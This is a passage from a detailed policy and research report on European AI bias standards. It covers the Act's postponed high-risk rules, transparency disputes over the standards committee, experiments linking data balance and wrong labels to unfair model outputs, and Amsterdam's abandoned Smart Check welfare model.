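| 14–16 October 2025 | CEN and CENELEC agree on exceptional measures to speed up the work |
| 8 July 2026 | EU legislators sign Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which postpones the high-risk rules |
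| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt EN 18286 |
| 14 October 2026 | The citation of EN 18286 takes effect |
| 28 February 2027 | M/613 expires |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules begin to apply to AI in Annex I products |

The October 2025 measures were meant to make the standards available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, the two organisations' technical boards asked JTC 21 to set up a small drafting group of already active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups would give final comments on each draft before the public enquiry. If the enquiry result was positive, CEN and CENELEC could publish the standard without a formal vote, and would then address the comments from the enquiry in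 the next version.

CEN-CENELEC called this exceptional and temporary, and said the boards had consulted the organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental groups. It is still a real loss for anyone who relies on the enquiry. For example, a consumer group might point out during the enquiry that a draft on bias ignores false positive rates, and the committee might agree. If the enquiry result were positive anyway, the first edition would appear without the correction. If the Commission then cited that edition, providers could rely on it until a new one replaced it. The Commission could refuse, but it would be under pressure to cite the edition because it had itself urged CEN and CENELEC to deal with the delays.

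In July 2026 the European Union also amended the Act to postpone the high-risk rules, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The rules for Annex III uses, such as lending, were postponed by 16 months. According to the recitals to the amending law, Regulation 2026/1744, the delay was partly because standards, common specifications and guidance were late, and partly because national authorities were set up late.

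A clause on existing systems could matter more to applicants than the new dates. The high-risk rules will apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. Under the recitals, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a model by then can keep selling that model as long as the design stays the same. If the loan-software company sold its first copy in November 2027, it could keep selling the unchanged tool to new banks for years without meeting the requirements or following any standard. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

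The postponement is an indirect drawback of leaving so much to standards. Legislators decided in 2024 that these systems needed rules, but the people the systems affect will wait longer for those rules because the standards were late. A reasonable defence of the postponement is that, without standards, companies would have spent heavily on guessing what the law required, and regulators in different countries might have reached different answers.

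### Asking engineers to settle what is fair

Davis and Schmidt argue that the Act "outsources many of its difficult normative questions" to bodies whose expertise is mainly technical. They see good reasons for using standards. Legislators can't foresee every technical development, companies get more legal certainty, and standards bodies can move faster, though events since have weakened that last point. But they object to what these particular standards have to decide.

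They describe a dilemma that other critics have also raised. A committee can answer the contested questions about bias itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so. Or it can seek consensus among groups whose interests diverge, which may be impossible when experts disagree on how to detect and correct bias. The resulting text might be too vague to help providers, or too prescriptive for the variety of AI systems and of values in society. In their view, CEN and CENELEC avoided the issue in TR 18115 and TS 12791, the documents on data and bias they had approved by mid-2025.

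The Commission's review worsens this dilemma. TS 12791 lets each provider choose the metric and the tolerance for bias, which seems to be the kind of choice the review criteria are supposed to exclude. By pushing the committee to write more precise requirements, the Commission also pushes it to make the moral decision itself.

Davis and Schmidt note that a European committee has an advantage over ISO because it doesn't need worldwide agreement and EU fundamental rights give it a common starting point. This helps with some questions, such as which groups a bias test should cover, since EU law lists protected characteristics. It helps much less in choosing between equal false positive rates and equal predictive values, because the law doesn't specify which non-discrimination requires.

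They also concede that criticising legislators for deferring to standards bodies is easier than finding an alternative within the EU's system. Parliament could have written the thresholds into the Act, but it would have needed different ones for lending, hiring and policing, and a new law each time the technology changed.

### The complaint about who sits on the committee

In July 2025, Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that studies lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman about the Commission's oversight of JTC 21. It argued that a few large companies dominated the work and that the public had a right to know who was drafting rules with legal effects. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants name the clients they represent, and make the committee's minutes and working documents public.

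In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing them. The second ruling eases the problem of standards that only paying customers can read, because anyone can now ask the Commission for a harmonised standard it has cited.

In its reply, the European Commission argued that these rulings don't apply to the drafting stage, since a standard has no legal effect until it is cited. It also said it didn't know the experts' affiliations. The committee's online platform shows only which national body appointed each person, and the code of conduct forbids participants to reveal who said what, or who they work for, when they use information from meetings outside the official minutes. On industry dominance, the Commission cited a March 2025 questionnaire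 in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents together make up more than half of JTC 21's experts.

That figure is fairly weak evidence against the complaint. The results are on a platform that requires a login, so outsiders can't see how many experts answered. The total includes "independents", some of whom could be the consultants whose clients the complainant wanted to know about. It also counts people rather than hours, although the interviews by Roberts and Ziosi suggest that large companies have their greatest advantage in hours. The complainant's own claim is equally hard to verify, for the same reason.

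The Commission's other arguments were better. Translating legal requirements into technical ones takes people who build AI systems, most of whom work for companies. If JTC 21 adopted the conflict-of-interest rules that apply to the Commission's expert groups, AI providers could not take part at all. This is a good reason not to copy those rules in full, but a committee can publish its members' employers without excluding anyone, so it hardly justifies keeping affiliations secret.

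The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, pressed the Commission on this point in an April 2026 letter, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*. She noted that the Court had not decided whether there might also be an overriding public interest in agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

In her decision of 25 November 2026, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration. According to her case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable, and finished standards undergo "meaningful substantive review" before it approves them. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies more open, and made a series of suggestions. The request for more openness is the headline of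 her press notice, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

The decision concerns the Commission's conduct, because CEN and CENELEC are private organisations and the complaint was not against them. It clears the Commission of neglecting its duties but does not settle whether the committee is balanced, and outsiders still lack the information to judge.

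### Replies to the legitimacy argument

Following harmonised standards is voluntary, so a provider that dislikes a standard's approach to bias may show in some other way that it meets the Act. This freedom is fairly real for the loan-software company, since providers of Annex III systems other than biometric ones can assess their own conformity whether or not they follow a standard. For some products under Annex I, this freedom is more expensive to use. If a product law lets manufacturers who follow harmonised standards avoid an outside assessment, a manufacturer whose product is a high-risk AI system can use that option only by also following harmonised standards or common specifications for all of the Act's essential requirements. The people affected have no such choice in either case, so a loan applicant can't opt out of a standard that her bank's supplier has adopted.

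The Commission's review is a stronger reply, because a public authority takes the final decision. The European Parliament and member states can also formally object to a standard after citation, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference. However, the Commission told the Ombudsman that it has no power to interfere with a standard's technical content as long as the standard was properly developed and matches the law. Where the law says only "appropriate", several very different standards could match it. The review can then exclude bad standards, but it doesn't make the choice among the others more democratic.

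The Commission has also tried to change who contributes to the standards. Davis and Schmidt report that a January 2025 draft of the new request instructed CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise" in fundamental rights and data protection. M/613 requires the two organisations to report regularly on how they have ensured that the standards conform with EU law in both areas, and on how they have helped small businesses and societal groups to participate effectively. These duties make it harder for a committee to ignore fundamental rights, but they don't specify how to resolve disagreements between experts on those rights.

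Some societal groups have had a substantial role. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning, pressing for clear requirements on consumer protection and accountability. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's task group on inclusiveness. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, chairs the working group on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment. Equinet, the network of national equality bodies, also takes part.

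These groups have modest resources, though. The EU gives ANEC an average of €1.37 million a year and the trade union confederation €366,000, which has to cover standards on every subject, not just AI. National standards bodies, not these groups, also cast the formal votes at CEN and CENELEC. The Commission acknowledges that such groups still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

Courts and regulators can still examine whether a system actually complies, and evidence can overturn the presumption. Under the amended Act, national authorities that enforce non-discrimination law can obtain a provider's documentation where they need it for their work. They do this through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that polices products on sale. For some systems, mainly those in which one company developed both the product and its underlying general-purpose model, the Commission's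 AI Office can inspect premises, order access to the system and impose fines. An equality body that obtained the loan company's test results could compare the groups' false positive rates for itself, whatever standard the company had followed.

This depends on a regulator having enough staff to investigate and a reason to suspect a problem, and a presumption of conformity gives it a reason to look elsewhere first. But the legislators evidently did not believe that compliance, presumed or real, would always be enough to prevent harm. Under Article 82 of the Act, if a market surveillance authority finds that a high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must require the company to remove that risk.

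## Experiments: whether good data predict fair results

The international data standards and the EU's AI Act both call for providers to examine their data, on the reasonable assumption that data quality affects how a system treats people. Researchers have tested this assumption by scoring public datasets for quality, training models on them and comparing the models' results for different groups.

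Much of this work concerns balance, which is how evenly a dataset divides into groups such as women and men. Balance is one of the characteristics that ISO/IEC 5259 added to the older list.

### Four measures of balance

In *A data quality approach to the identification of discrimination risk* (2021), Vetrò, Torchiano and Mecati proposed treating imbalance as a warning sign, as ISO's risk standard treats other sources of risk. They adapted four indices already used in fields such as ecology and economics. In the formulas below, m is the number of groups, f is each group's share of the data, and Σ means the sum over all groups. Every index runs from 0, when everyone belongs to one group, to 1, when the groups are equal in size.

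| Index | Formula | Value for a 90/10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Gini | m/(m − 1) × (1 − Σf²) | 2 × (1 − 0.82) = 0.36 |
| Shannon | −Σ(f × ln f)/ln m | 0.325/0.693 = 0.47 |
| Simpson | 1/(m − 1) × (1/Σf² − 1) | 1/0.82 − 1 = 0.22 |
| Imbalance ratio | smallest f/largest f | 0.1/0.9 = 0.11 |

For the 90/10 split, Σf² is 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, which is the chance that two people picked at random belong to the same group. The imbalance ratio depends only on the sizes of the smallest and largest groups, so a single empty category makes it zero.

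Vetrò and colleagues treated any value below 0.33 as a sign of higher risk. By that rule, a dataset with 900 men and 100 women counts as risky on the Simpson index and the imbalance ratio, but not on the other two indexes. A developer who could choose the index could therefore determine whether the dataset counts as risky.

### The Turin study of 2021

The three researchers, all at the Politecnico di Torino, first checked the indices against their own judgment of 23 artificial distributions. The imbalance ratio matched their judgment most often, in 88% of cases, and the Gini and Shannon indices least often, in 58%.

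The researchers then used six public datasets, covering adult and juvenile reoffending, credit card defaults in Taiwan, German bank loans, US incomes and Portuguese school grades. The two justice datasets already contained risk scores. For the others, the researchers trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on 70% of the records and tested it on the rest. They calculated the four indices for 30 attributes, such as sex, age and country of origin, and compared them with the gaps between groups in three measures: the share of people who received a positive prediction, the true positive rate and the false positive rate.

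If imbalance predicts unfairness, balance should correlate negatively with the size of the gaps. The imbalance ratio was the best predictor, with rank correlations of −0.51 for positive predictions, −0.67 for true positive rates and −0.29 for false positive rates. The Gini index's correlations were −0.28, −0.47 and 0.01. All four indices predicted gaps in false positive rates least well. In the loan example, these rates measure how often the bank refuses reliable applicants.

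Correlations don't measure how often a warning would have been right. Vetrò and colleagues published the values for every attribute but didn't specify how large a gap must be to count as unfair. If a gap of 20 percentage points or more on any of the three measures counts as unfair, 20 of the 30 attributes had unfair results, and the indices performed as follows.

| Index | Attributes flagged as risky | Unfair results missed (out of 20) | False alarms (out of 10) |
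|---|---|---|---|
| Imbalance ratio | 23 | 1 | 4 |
| Simpson | 8 | 15 | 3 |
| Gini | 3 | 18 | 1 |
| Shannon | 2 | 18 | 0 |

The imbalance ratio identified most of the unfair results, largely by flagging most of the attributes. Of the 21 attributes with three or more categories, it flagged 20, three of which had fair results, and the one it didn't flag had an unfair result. Flagging all 21 without calculating the ratio would have been slightly more accurate. The ratio was more informative for the nine attributes with two categories, where it flagged both unfair results and one fair one.

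Some of the gaps may also be noise. Half of the 20 unfair results come from the school data, and the mathematics dataset has only 395 pupils. A test set of 30% would contain about 119 pupils across eight ages. If only two of them were 21, the predicted pass rate for that age could only be 0%, 50% or 100%, and a large gap could easily appear by chance. Small categories lower the imbalance ratio and make the gaps noisier, so low ratios and large gaps would occur together even if the model were fair.

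Vetrò and colleagues called their study exploratory and acknowledged that factors other than imbalance might explain the results. They presented the indices as a prompt for people to look more closely, not as an automatic test. This use is sensible because the indices are easy to calculate, and developers can calculate them before training a model.

### 4,500 altered datasets

Mecati, Vetrò and Torchiano (2022), in *Detecting Risk of Biased Output with Balance Measures*, varied the balance within datasets, because comparing existing datasets can't separate the effect of balance from that of their other differences. They resampled five datasets so that the rarer sex made up between about 1% and 50% of the records. They made 100 random versions of each dataset at each of nine levels of balance, and trained a model on each of the 4,500 resulting datasets.

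Very low balance generally went with larger gaps. The researchers suggested tentative danger thresholds of 0.4 for Gini, 0.5 for Shannon, 0.3 for Simpson and 0.15 for the imbalance ratio. A 90/10 split falls below all four, so the disagreement in the earlier study came largely from using one threshold for indices with different scales.

The pattern was much weaker in two of the five datasets, on credit cards and incomes. In these two, it was absent for three of the five unfairness measures, even when the data contained almost no one of one sex. They are also by far the largest datasets, with 30,000 and 32,561 records, while the other three have between 395 and 1,000. The resampling also changed the test sets, so one from the mathematics data with 1% of one sex would contain about one pupil of that sex. Noise again seems a plausible explanation for part of the effect, though the datasets differ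 in other ways.

Fairness scores can also change for reasons that have little to do with the model. In *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance* (2024), Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues examined how these scores change with the proportions of the groups and of positive and negative outcomes. If an experiment alters those proportions in its test data, any change in the score may be partly due to the proportions rather than the model.

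The Turin group has since extended the method to combinations of attributes, such as sex together with ethnicity. In *Measuring Imbalance on Intersectional Protected Attributes and on Target Variable*, Mecati, Torchiano and colleagues report that balance measures on these combinations helped to detect unfairness, but not for every pairing of balance measure and fairness criterion. They advise choosing the measure and the criterion to suit the application.

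Members of the group also accept that high ISO data-quality scores are not enough. In *Experience*, Rondina, Vetrò and colleagues linked the traditional ISO measures to four of six ethical challenges, including unfair outcomes and the difficulty of tracing harm to its cause. They added balance and documentation to cover the other two, which are conclusions that nobody can scrutinise and the effects of algorithms on society as a whole. They based these links on reasoning, not on an experiment.

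### Missing people and wrong labels

A model learns to reproduce labels, which are recorded answers such as whether a borrower defaulted. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2025) compared the effect of wrong labels with that of people missing from the data, using five tabular datasets and two collections of medical images.

In one set of experiments, the researchers removed 20%, 80% or all of a disadvantaged group from the training data. In another, they kept everyone but reversed the same proportions of the group's favourable labels, so that a woman with a high income, for example, appeared as a low earner. They left the test data unaltered, which avoids the main weakness of the 2022 Turin experiment, and repeated each run ten times.

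The table shows the gap in true positive rates between the advantaged and disadvantaged groups, in percentage points. In the income data, this is the difference between the share of high-earning men and the share of high-earning women whom the model classifies as high earners. The models in the tables are logistic regressions.

| Prediction and disadvantaged group | Original data | 80% of group removed | Whole group removed | 20% of favourable labels reversed | All favourable labels reversed |
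|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income: women | 8 | 9 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Income: unmarried people | 36 | 37 | 29 | 43 | 63 |
| Reoffending: Black defendants | 17 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 15 |
| Local crime rate: non-white communities | 33 | 30 | 28 | 39 | 67 |
| Employment: non-white people | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Credit risk: people aged 25 or under | 7 | 7 | 6 | 10 | 25 |
| Chest disease on X-rays: women | 1 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
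| Skin tumours: people with very dark skin | 9 | 11 | 11 | 16 | 28 |

Removing four fifths of the group hardly changed the gap anywhere. Removing the whole group clearly increased it in two cases, women's incomes and women's X-rays, and reduced it for unmarried people. Reversing labels did much more damage in most of the datasets, though not in the reoffending and employment data, where none of the changes was statistically significant.

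In the most striking case, reversing the income labels of a fifth of the high-earning women widened the gap as much as removing every woman from the training data. Women make up 32% of that dataset, and 11.4% of them are high earners, so the reversal altered only about 0.7% of all the labels.

Leaving people out of the training data probably mattered so little because education and working hours predict income in roughly the same way for men and women, so a model trained only on men can do fairly well on women. Leaving a group out should matter more where the relationship differs between groups, so the result may not carry over to every kind of data. Ceccon and colleagues warn against using the result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. They recommend using scarce data from disadvantaged groups mainly to test models, which supports the requirement for representative test data in TS 12791,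 the ISO/IEC document on treating bias.

They also suggest that when labels are slightly biased, leaving the disadvantaged group out of the training data may be better for its members than including it. The evidence for this is weaker. When a fifth of the favourable labels were reversed, leaving the group out narrowed the gap in six of the eight cases, but in five of those six the change was smaller than its standard deviation.

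### How a model discriminates without knowing who is who

None of these models received the sensitive attribute as an input. They could treat women differently only through proxies, which are other fields that reveal a person's sex. The income data include a field for family relationships, with values such as "Husband" and "Wife", so a model can largely infer sex without a separate field for it.

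Ceccon and colleagues measured the strength of the proxies by training a second model to predict the sensitive attribute from the other fields. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this model scored 0.93 for sex in the income data but only 0.68 for ethnicity in the employment data. When proxies are strong, the main model can learn to predict lower incomes for people whose other fields resemble women's, so the wrong labels mostly harm women. When proxies are weak, the model can't distinguish the group with wrong labels, so it predicts fewer good outcomes for everyone and the gap grows less.

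Removing the strongest proxies one at a time from the income data weakened the effect of the wrong labels. A bank could similarly remove postcodes that closely track ethnicity. But removing a field can also remove useful information, and it leaves the wrong labels in place.

### Why the scores don't change when a label is wrong

In the earlier example, 250 of the 1,000 loan records were women's. Suppose 225 of these women repaid their loans, but staff recorded 45 of them as defaulting, perhaps because branch managers quietly forgave men's late payments but recorded women's.

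| Score | With correct labels | With 45 wrong labels |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness of the default column | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Syntactic accuracy of the default column | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imbalance ratio for sex | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Gini index for sex | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Recorded default rate among women | 10% | 28% |

A wrong label doesn't change completeness or syntactic accuracy, because the cell is still filled and "defaulted" is a permitted value. It doesn't change the balance indices either, because they depend only on the number of women and men. No threshold for these scores would therefore catch the error.

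The women's default rate changes, but an analyst who saw 28% couldn't tell from the table whether women had really defaulted more often. Checking semantic accuracy against another record of who paid would find the mistakes, but the overall score would still be 955/1,000, or 0.955, which many people would consider good.

Testing the finished tool may not reveal these mistakes either, because developers usually test it on a part of their data that contains the same mistakes. If a reliable woman's record wrongly shows a default and the tool predicts that she will default, the test counts the prediction as correct. Ceccon and colleagues therefore see a high risk that label bias will go undetected.

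They propose a partial remedy, the Data Bias Profile, which describes a dataset with three numbers. The first two are the difference between the groups' shares of the data and the strength of the proxies. The third, separation difference, measures how much better a model ranks favourable cases above unfavourable ones for the advantaged group than for the disadvantaged group. Wrong labels blur the distinction between the two kinds of case, so they should raise this number.

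In the designers' tests, each number changed mainly in response to the fault it was meant to detect, although separation difference barely changed in the reoffending data. The profile has no thresholds yet, and its designers call it a proof of concept. They also accept that distinguishing biased data from accurate data about groups that really differ may be impossible. If errors follow a regular pattern that a model can learn, the wrong labels may be as easy to separate as correct ones, and the number meant to detect them may not rise.

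### ETSI's 18 metrics on engines and incomes

Standards bodies have begun to include label quality and bias in their measures of data quality. ETSI's *Development and identification of Data Quality Metrics* (TR 104 180, 2026) defines 18 metrics. Most are familiar, such as completeness, accuracy, consistency, timeliness and traceability. Others cover anonymity, confidentiality, label quality, measurement bias and representation bias. The document is only a Technical Report, but it recommends that ETSI turn the definitions into a formal specification with standard test methods.

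ETSI, the European telecommunications standards body, tried ten of the metrics on a NASA dataset of 100 simulated aircraft engines running until they failed. The data scored 100% for completeness, accuracy, precision, availability and integrity. They scored 75% for traceability because the units of some sensors were unclear.

The accuracy score cannot detect a constant error. ETSI examined one temperature sensor on one engine and counted a reading as accurate if it lay within three standard deviations of that sensor's own average, so a sensor that always read ten degrees too high would also have passed. The separate metric for measurement bias is meant to detect such errors, but it requires a trustworthy reference value, and ETSI had to assume one for the engines.

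The second dataset was the US census extract that Ceccon and colleagues also used. It contains 32,561 training records from 1994, and developers use it to practise predicting who earns more than $50,000.

| Metric | Result on the census data |
|---|---|
| Completeness | 99.1% |
| Uniqueness | 99.93% |
| Consistency | 100% |
| Coverage of racial categories | 100% |
| Label quality | 100% |
| Representation bias: women's high-income rate divided by men's | 0.36 |
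| Highest risk of identifying a person | 100% |
| Confidentiality | 0% |

These data are excellent by the traditional measures, but only 10.9% of the women are high earners, compared with 30.6% of the men. The ratio of these rates is 0.36, far below the 0.8 that ETSI gives as a common warning level. A company that reported only the first five rows could present the dataset as nearly perfect.

Two of the perfect scores come from very lenient checks. Coverage is 100% because all five racial categories appear in the data, and it would still be 100% if one of them contained a single person. For label quality, ETSI checked the 153 people (0.5% of the dataset) with capital gains above $50,000, whose incomes must also exceed $50,000, and found that all had the right label. The check provides no information about the other 99.5%, including nearly all the women whose labels Ceccon and colleagues reversed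 in their experiment. ETSI acknowledges that without an outside source, such as tax records, it is often impossible to calculate the true accuracy of data about people.

Despite its name, the metric for representation bias, which gave the ratio of 0.36, compares outcomes, not numbers of people. A low ratio may mean that the data are wrong, but it may equally mean that they accurately record an unequal labour market. In the second case, correcting errors won't remove the gap, and someone has to decide whether a model should learn from it.

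Still, the document improves on a list that covers only completeness and consistency, because it puts the gap between women and men in the same report as the traditional scores, where readers are unlikely to miss it. Diego Lopez, who chairs the ETSI committee responsible, told Help Net Security that the metrics provide "a common language for assessing data quality" (*18 ways to check whether data can be trusted for AI*). The working group has also released an open-source tool that scores datasets automatically.

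### An algorithm that predicted costs instead of illness

The best-known real case of label bias comes from American health care. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that helped hospitals choose patients for a programme of extra care. The programme was meant for people with serious health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost.

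The algorithm predicted cost about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so a Black patient had to be sicker to get the same score. Black patients made up 17.7% of those whose scores qualified them automatically for the programme. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%.

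The researchers then worked with the developer to change what the algorithm predicted. In the developer's national data, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. When the algorithm predicted a combination of health and cost instead, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

These figures describe an algorithm as it was in 2019, not the tools hospitals use now. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services issued a rule requiring health-care organisations that receive federal funds to make reasonable efforts to identify and reduce the risk of discrimination from such tools.

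This fault would have been hard to find with a data-quality score, because the cost records could have been complete, consistent and correct. Vetrò and colleagues cite the case in the introduction to their 2021 study as an example of imbalanced data leading to unfair results, but from their own description, the cause seems to be the choice of cost as the target. More records of Black patients would have given the algorithm more examples of the same misleading target.

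A developer can look for this kind of fault by trying several targets and comparing who benefits under each one, as Ceccon and colleagues recommend. A lender, for example, might compare "missed one payment" with "never repaid the loan". A standard could require this comparison without deciding which target is right. The question of which target to use also arises in the public sector, for example with the labels used to train Amsterdam's welfare model.

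### From public datasets to organisations

Ceccon and colleagues changed one thing at a time, so their experiments are good evidence about causes. They show that a small number of wrong labels can make a model much less fair while its data's completeness and balance scores stay the same. This is enough to reject a guarantee based on those scores alone, but it is not a counterexample to a whole standard such as TS 12791, which requires teams to examine their data sources. A team that did this conscientiously might have asked why women's late payments appeared in the records and men's didn't.

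The evidence is also narrow, despite the number of studies. The Turin studies of 2021 and 2022, Ceccon and colleagues, and ETSI all used the same 1994 census extract. Three of the four also used the German loan data, which date from 1973 to 1975. Most of the models were simple, and none was a large language model like those companies now build into many products. The researchers could restore the original labels and treat them as correct, but a bank usually has only the labels it recorded.

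A more direct experiment, which none of these studies ran, would be to give the same faulty dataset to several development teams, ask a randomly chosen half to follow a standard, and count how many teams in each half found the fault. This would test the procedures as well as the scores, and show whether following the standard made a fair result more likely.

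## A field trial: Amsterdam's welfare model built to responsible-AI guidelines

Amsterdam ran something closer to a field trial than the experiments on public datasets, which affected nobody's income. From 2019, the city followed guidelines for responsible AI in developing Smart Check, a model meant to select welfare applications for staff to investigate. In 2023 it tested the model on nearly 1,600 real applications. The model wrongly flagged some groups more often than others, and the city abandoned it.

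The investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw jointly investigated the project. Their main article, republished by the Pulitzer Center as *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), draws on interviews with officials, critics and advocates for welfare recipients. The figures come from a companion analysis, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the journalists designed tests for officials to run on the real data and received only totals for each group. They had to trust the city's numbers, though they saw no sign that anyone had altered them.

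### How the city built the model

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker looks for irregularities and passes suspicious applications to investigators. The investigators can request bank statements, summon the applicant and sometimes visit her home unannounced. They find no evidence of wrongdoing in more than half of these investigations. The city wanted its Smart Check model to take over the first screening so that the city could investigate fewer people and find real problems in a larger share of cases. It also wanted the model to be less biased than its caseworkers.

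Dutch officials had good reason to be careful. The authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud after an algorithm helped select them. Most of the parents were migrants or the children of migrants. The scandal led the national government to resign in 2021.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that makes it fairly easy to see how each feature affects a prediction. It used 15 features, including the applicant's assets, any earlier benefits and the number of addresses on file. The developers left out gender, nationality and age, and tried to avoid stand-ins for them such as postcodes. The model gave each application a risk score and flagged those above 0.56. One employee then checked whether a flagged application needed investigating, a second investigated it, and a third decided on the benefit.

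The city's entry in the national Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists assessments of the effects on data protection and human rights, an AI impact assessment, and an ethics guide. The city also wrote instructions and trained staff so that they wouldn't trust the model too readily. It consulted its data protection officer, a municipal privacy commission and the consulting firm Deloitte, all of which approved the project. Academics and the digital rights advocate Hans de Zwart also gave advice.

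The people the model would assess were much less favourable. In late 2021 the developers presented it to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 citizens and representatives of interest groups, including benefit recipients. In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop the project. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024), the city's account of the consultation, reports that the council considered it discriminatory to treat age as a risk factor and disproportionate to process so much personal data to find a few irregularities. The council put the share of fraudulent applications at around 3%. The developers removed age and some other variables and continued the project.

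Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* concludes that Amsterdam followed "every piece of advice in the Responsible AI playbook". That seems fair, since the guidelines call for consultation but evidently didn't oblige the city to accept the views of those it consulted. ISO/IEC TS 12791 has the same gap, since it requires stakeholders to state whether they are satisfied but doesn't require them to be.

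### Four measures of the first model

The developers trained the model on 3,400 past investigations and first ran it in May 2022, on applications from the previous year. Experts re-examined the cases it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports' analysis gives the following results by nationality.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the group flagged | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
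| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged people as a share of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged people as a share of the whole group | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
| False positive rate: wrongly flagged people as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

The model treated Dutch applicants slightly worse by the false discovery rate, because its flags were wrong more often for them. It treated non-Dutch applicants worse by the other three measures. They were about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged when the comparison includes all applicants, and 70% more likely when it includes only people who needed no investigation. The model would have failed the four-fifths threshold from the loan example if it had applied here, since 47% of non-Dutch applicants were left unflagged, compared with 65% of Dutch applicants,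 a ratio of 0.72.

The verdicts differ partly because the groups had different base rates. The figures imply that about 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the non-Dutch ones in these data were labeled worth investigating. This difference doesn't prove that non-Dutch applicants made more errors. The city admitted that its labels were open to subjective interpretation, so they may have been biased.

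The model was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Leaving nationality and gender out of the features did not prevent this.

The city then tested its own caseworkers for bias, a step the Pulitzer Center's article describes as rare. They tended to make the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often. Overall, though, the first model showed more bias against vulnerable groups than the caseworkers did.

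### Why the city chose the false positive share

Amsterdam decided that the model would be fair if the false positive share was the same in each group. It chose this measure mainly because needless investigations harm applicants, and equal shares would spread that burden evenly. The city rejected the false discovery rate, which it thought reflected the efficiency of the predictions too much and the overall effect on vulnerable groups too little.

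This fits the advice in the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022), a guide for developers. The handbook distinguishes systems that help people, such as those that allocate subsidies, from systems that can hurt them, such as fraud detection. For the second kind, it recommends comparing false positives across groups. It adds that the false positive share is practical to use because it requires only the number of people wrongly flagged and the size of each group. To calculate the false positive rate, the city would also need to know how many unflagged applicants had done nothing wrong, but it normally doesn't investigate them.

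The choice had a cost that is easy to miss. The two measures are related by a simple formula, in which p is the base rate:

False positive share = (1 − p) × false positive rate

If the city had lowered the share of all non-Dutch applicants who were wrongly flagged to the Dutch figure of 13.7%, and the base rates had stayed the same, the false positive rate would have been 34% (0.137/0.403) for non-Dutch applicants and 26% for Dutch applicants. The model would have met the city's definition of fairness exactly, but a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong would still have been about a third more likely than a Dutch one to face investigation.

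There is no sign that the city chose its metric to make the model look good. The false discovery rate would have done that better, because it made the model look lenient towards non-Dutch applicants. But the choice of metric depends on whom the comparison should protect. An applicant who knows that her papers are in order would probably care more about the false positive rate.

The handbook also leads developers to the false positive share only if they trust their labels. If they don't, it directs them to an approach that examines how a decision would change if a person's characteristics changed. Given what the city said about its own labels, there was reason to doubt that it should trust them. The handbook also contains some confusing errors. It calls the share of people selected the "positive predictive value", and the formula it gives for equalized odds is the formula for positive predictive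 value. Agreed definitions would help prevent such mistakes.

### Reweighting the training data

The team knew the city would cancel the project if they couldn't reduce the bias, so they changed how much each past case counted in training. Among cases labelled worth investigating, they gave more weight to applicants with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among the other cases, they did the reverse.

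To see how a simple version of the method works, suppose the training data contain 100 applicants from each group, and caseworkers labelled 40 of the Western applicants and 60 of the non-Western ones as worth investigating. The developers count each of those 40 as 1.25 cases and each of those 60 as 0.83, so both groups have 50 such cases. They then count each remaining Western applicant as 0.83 and each remaining non-Western applicant as 1.25, so each group still totals 100. In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts the label, so the model is less likely to learn to treat features associated with a non-Western nationality as signs of risk.

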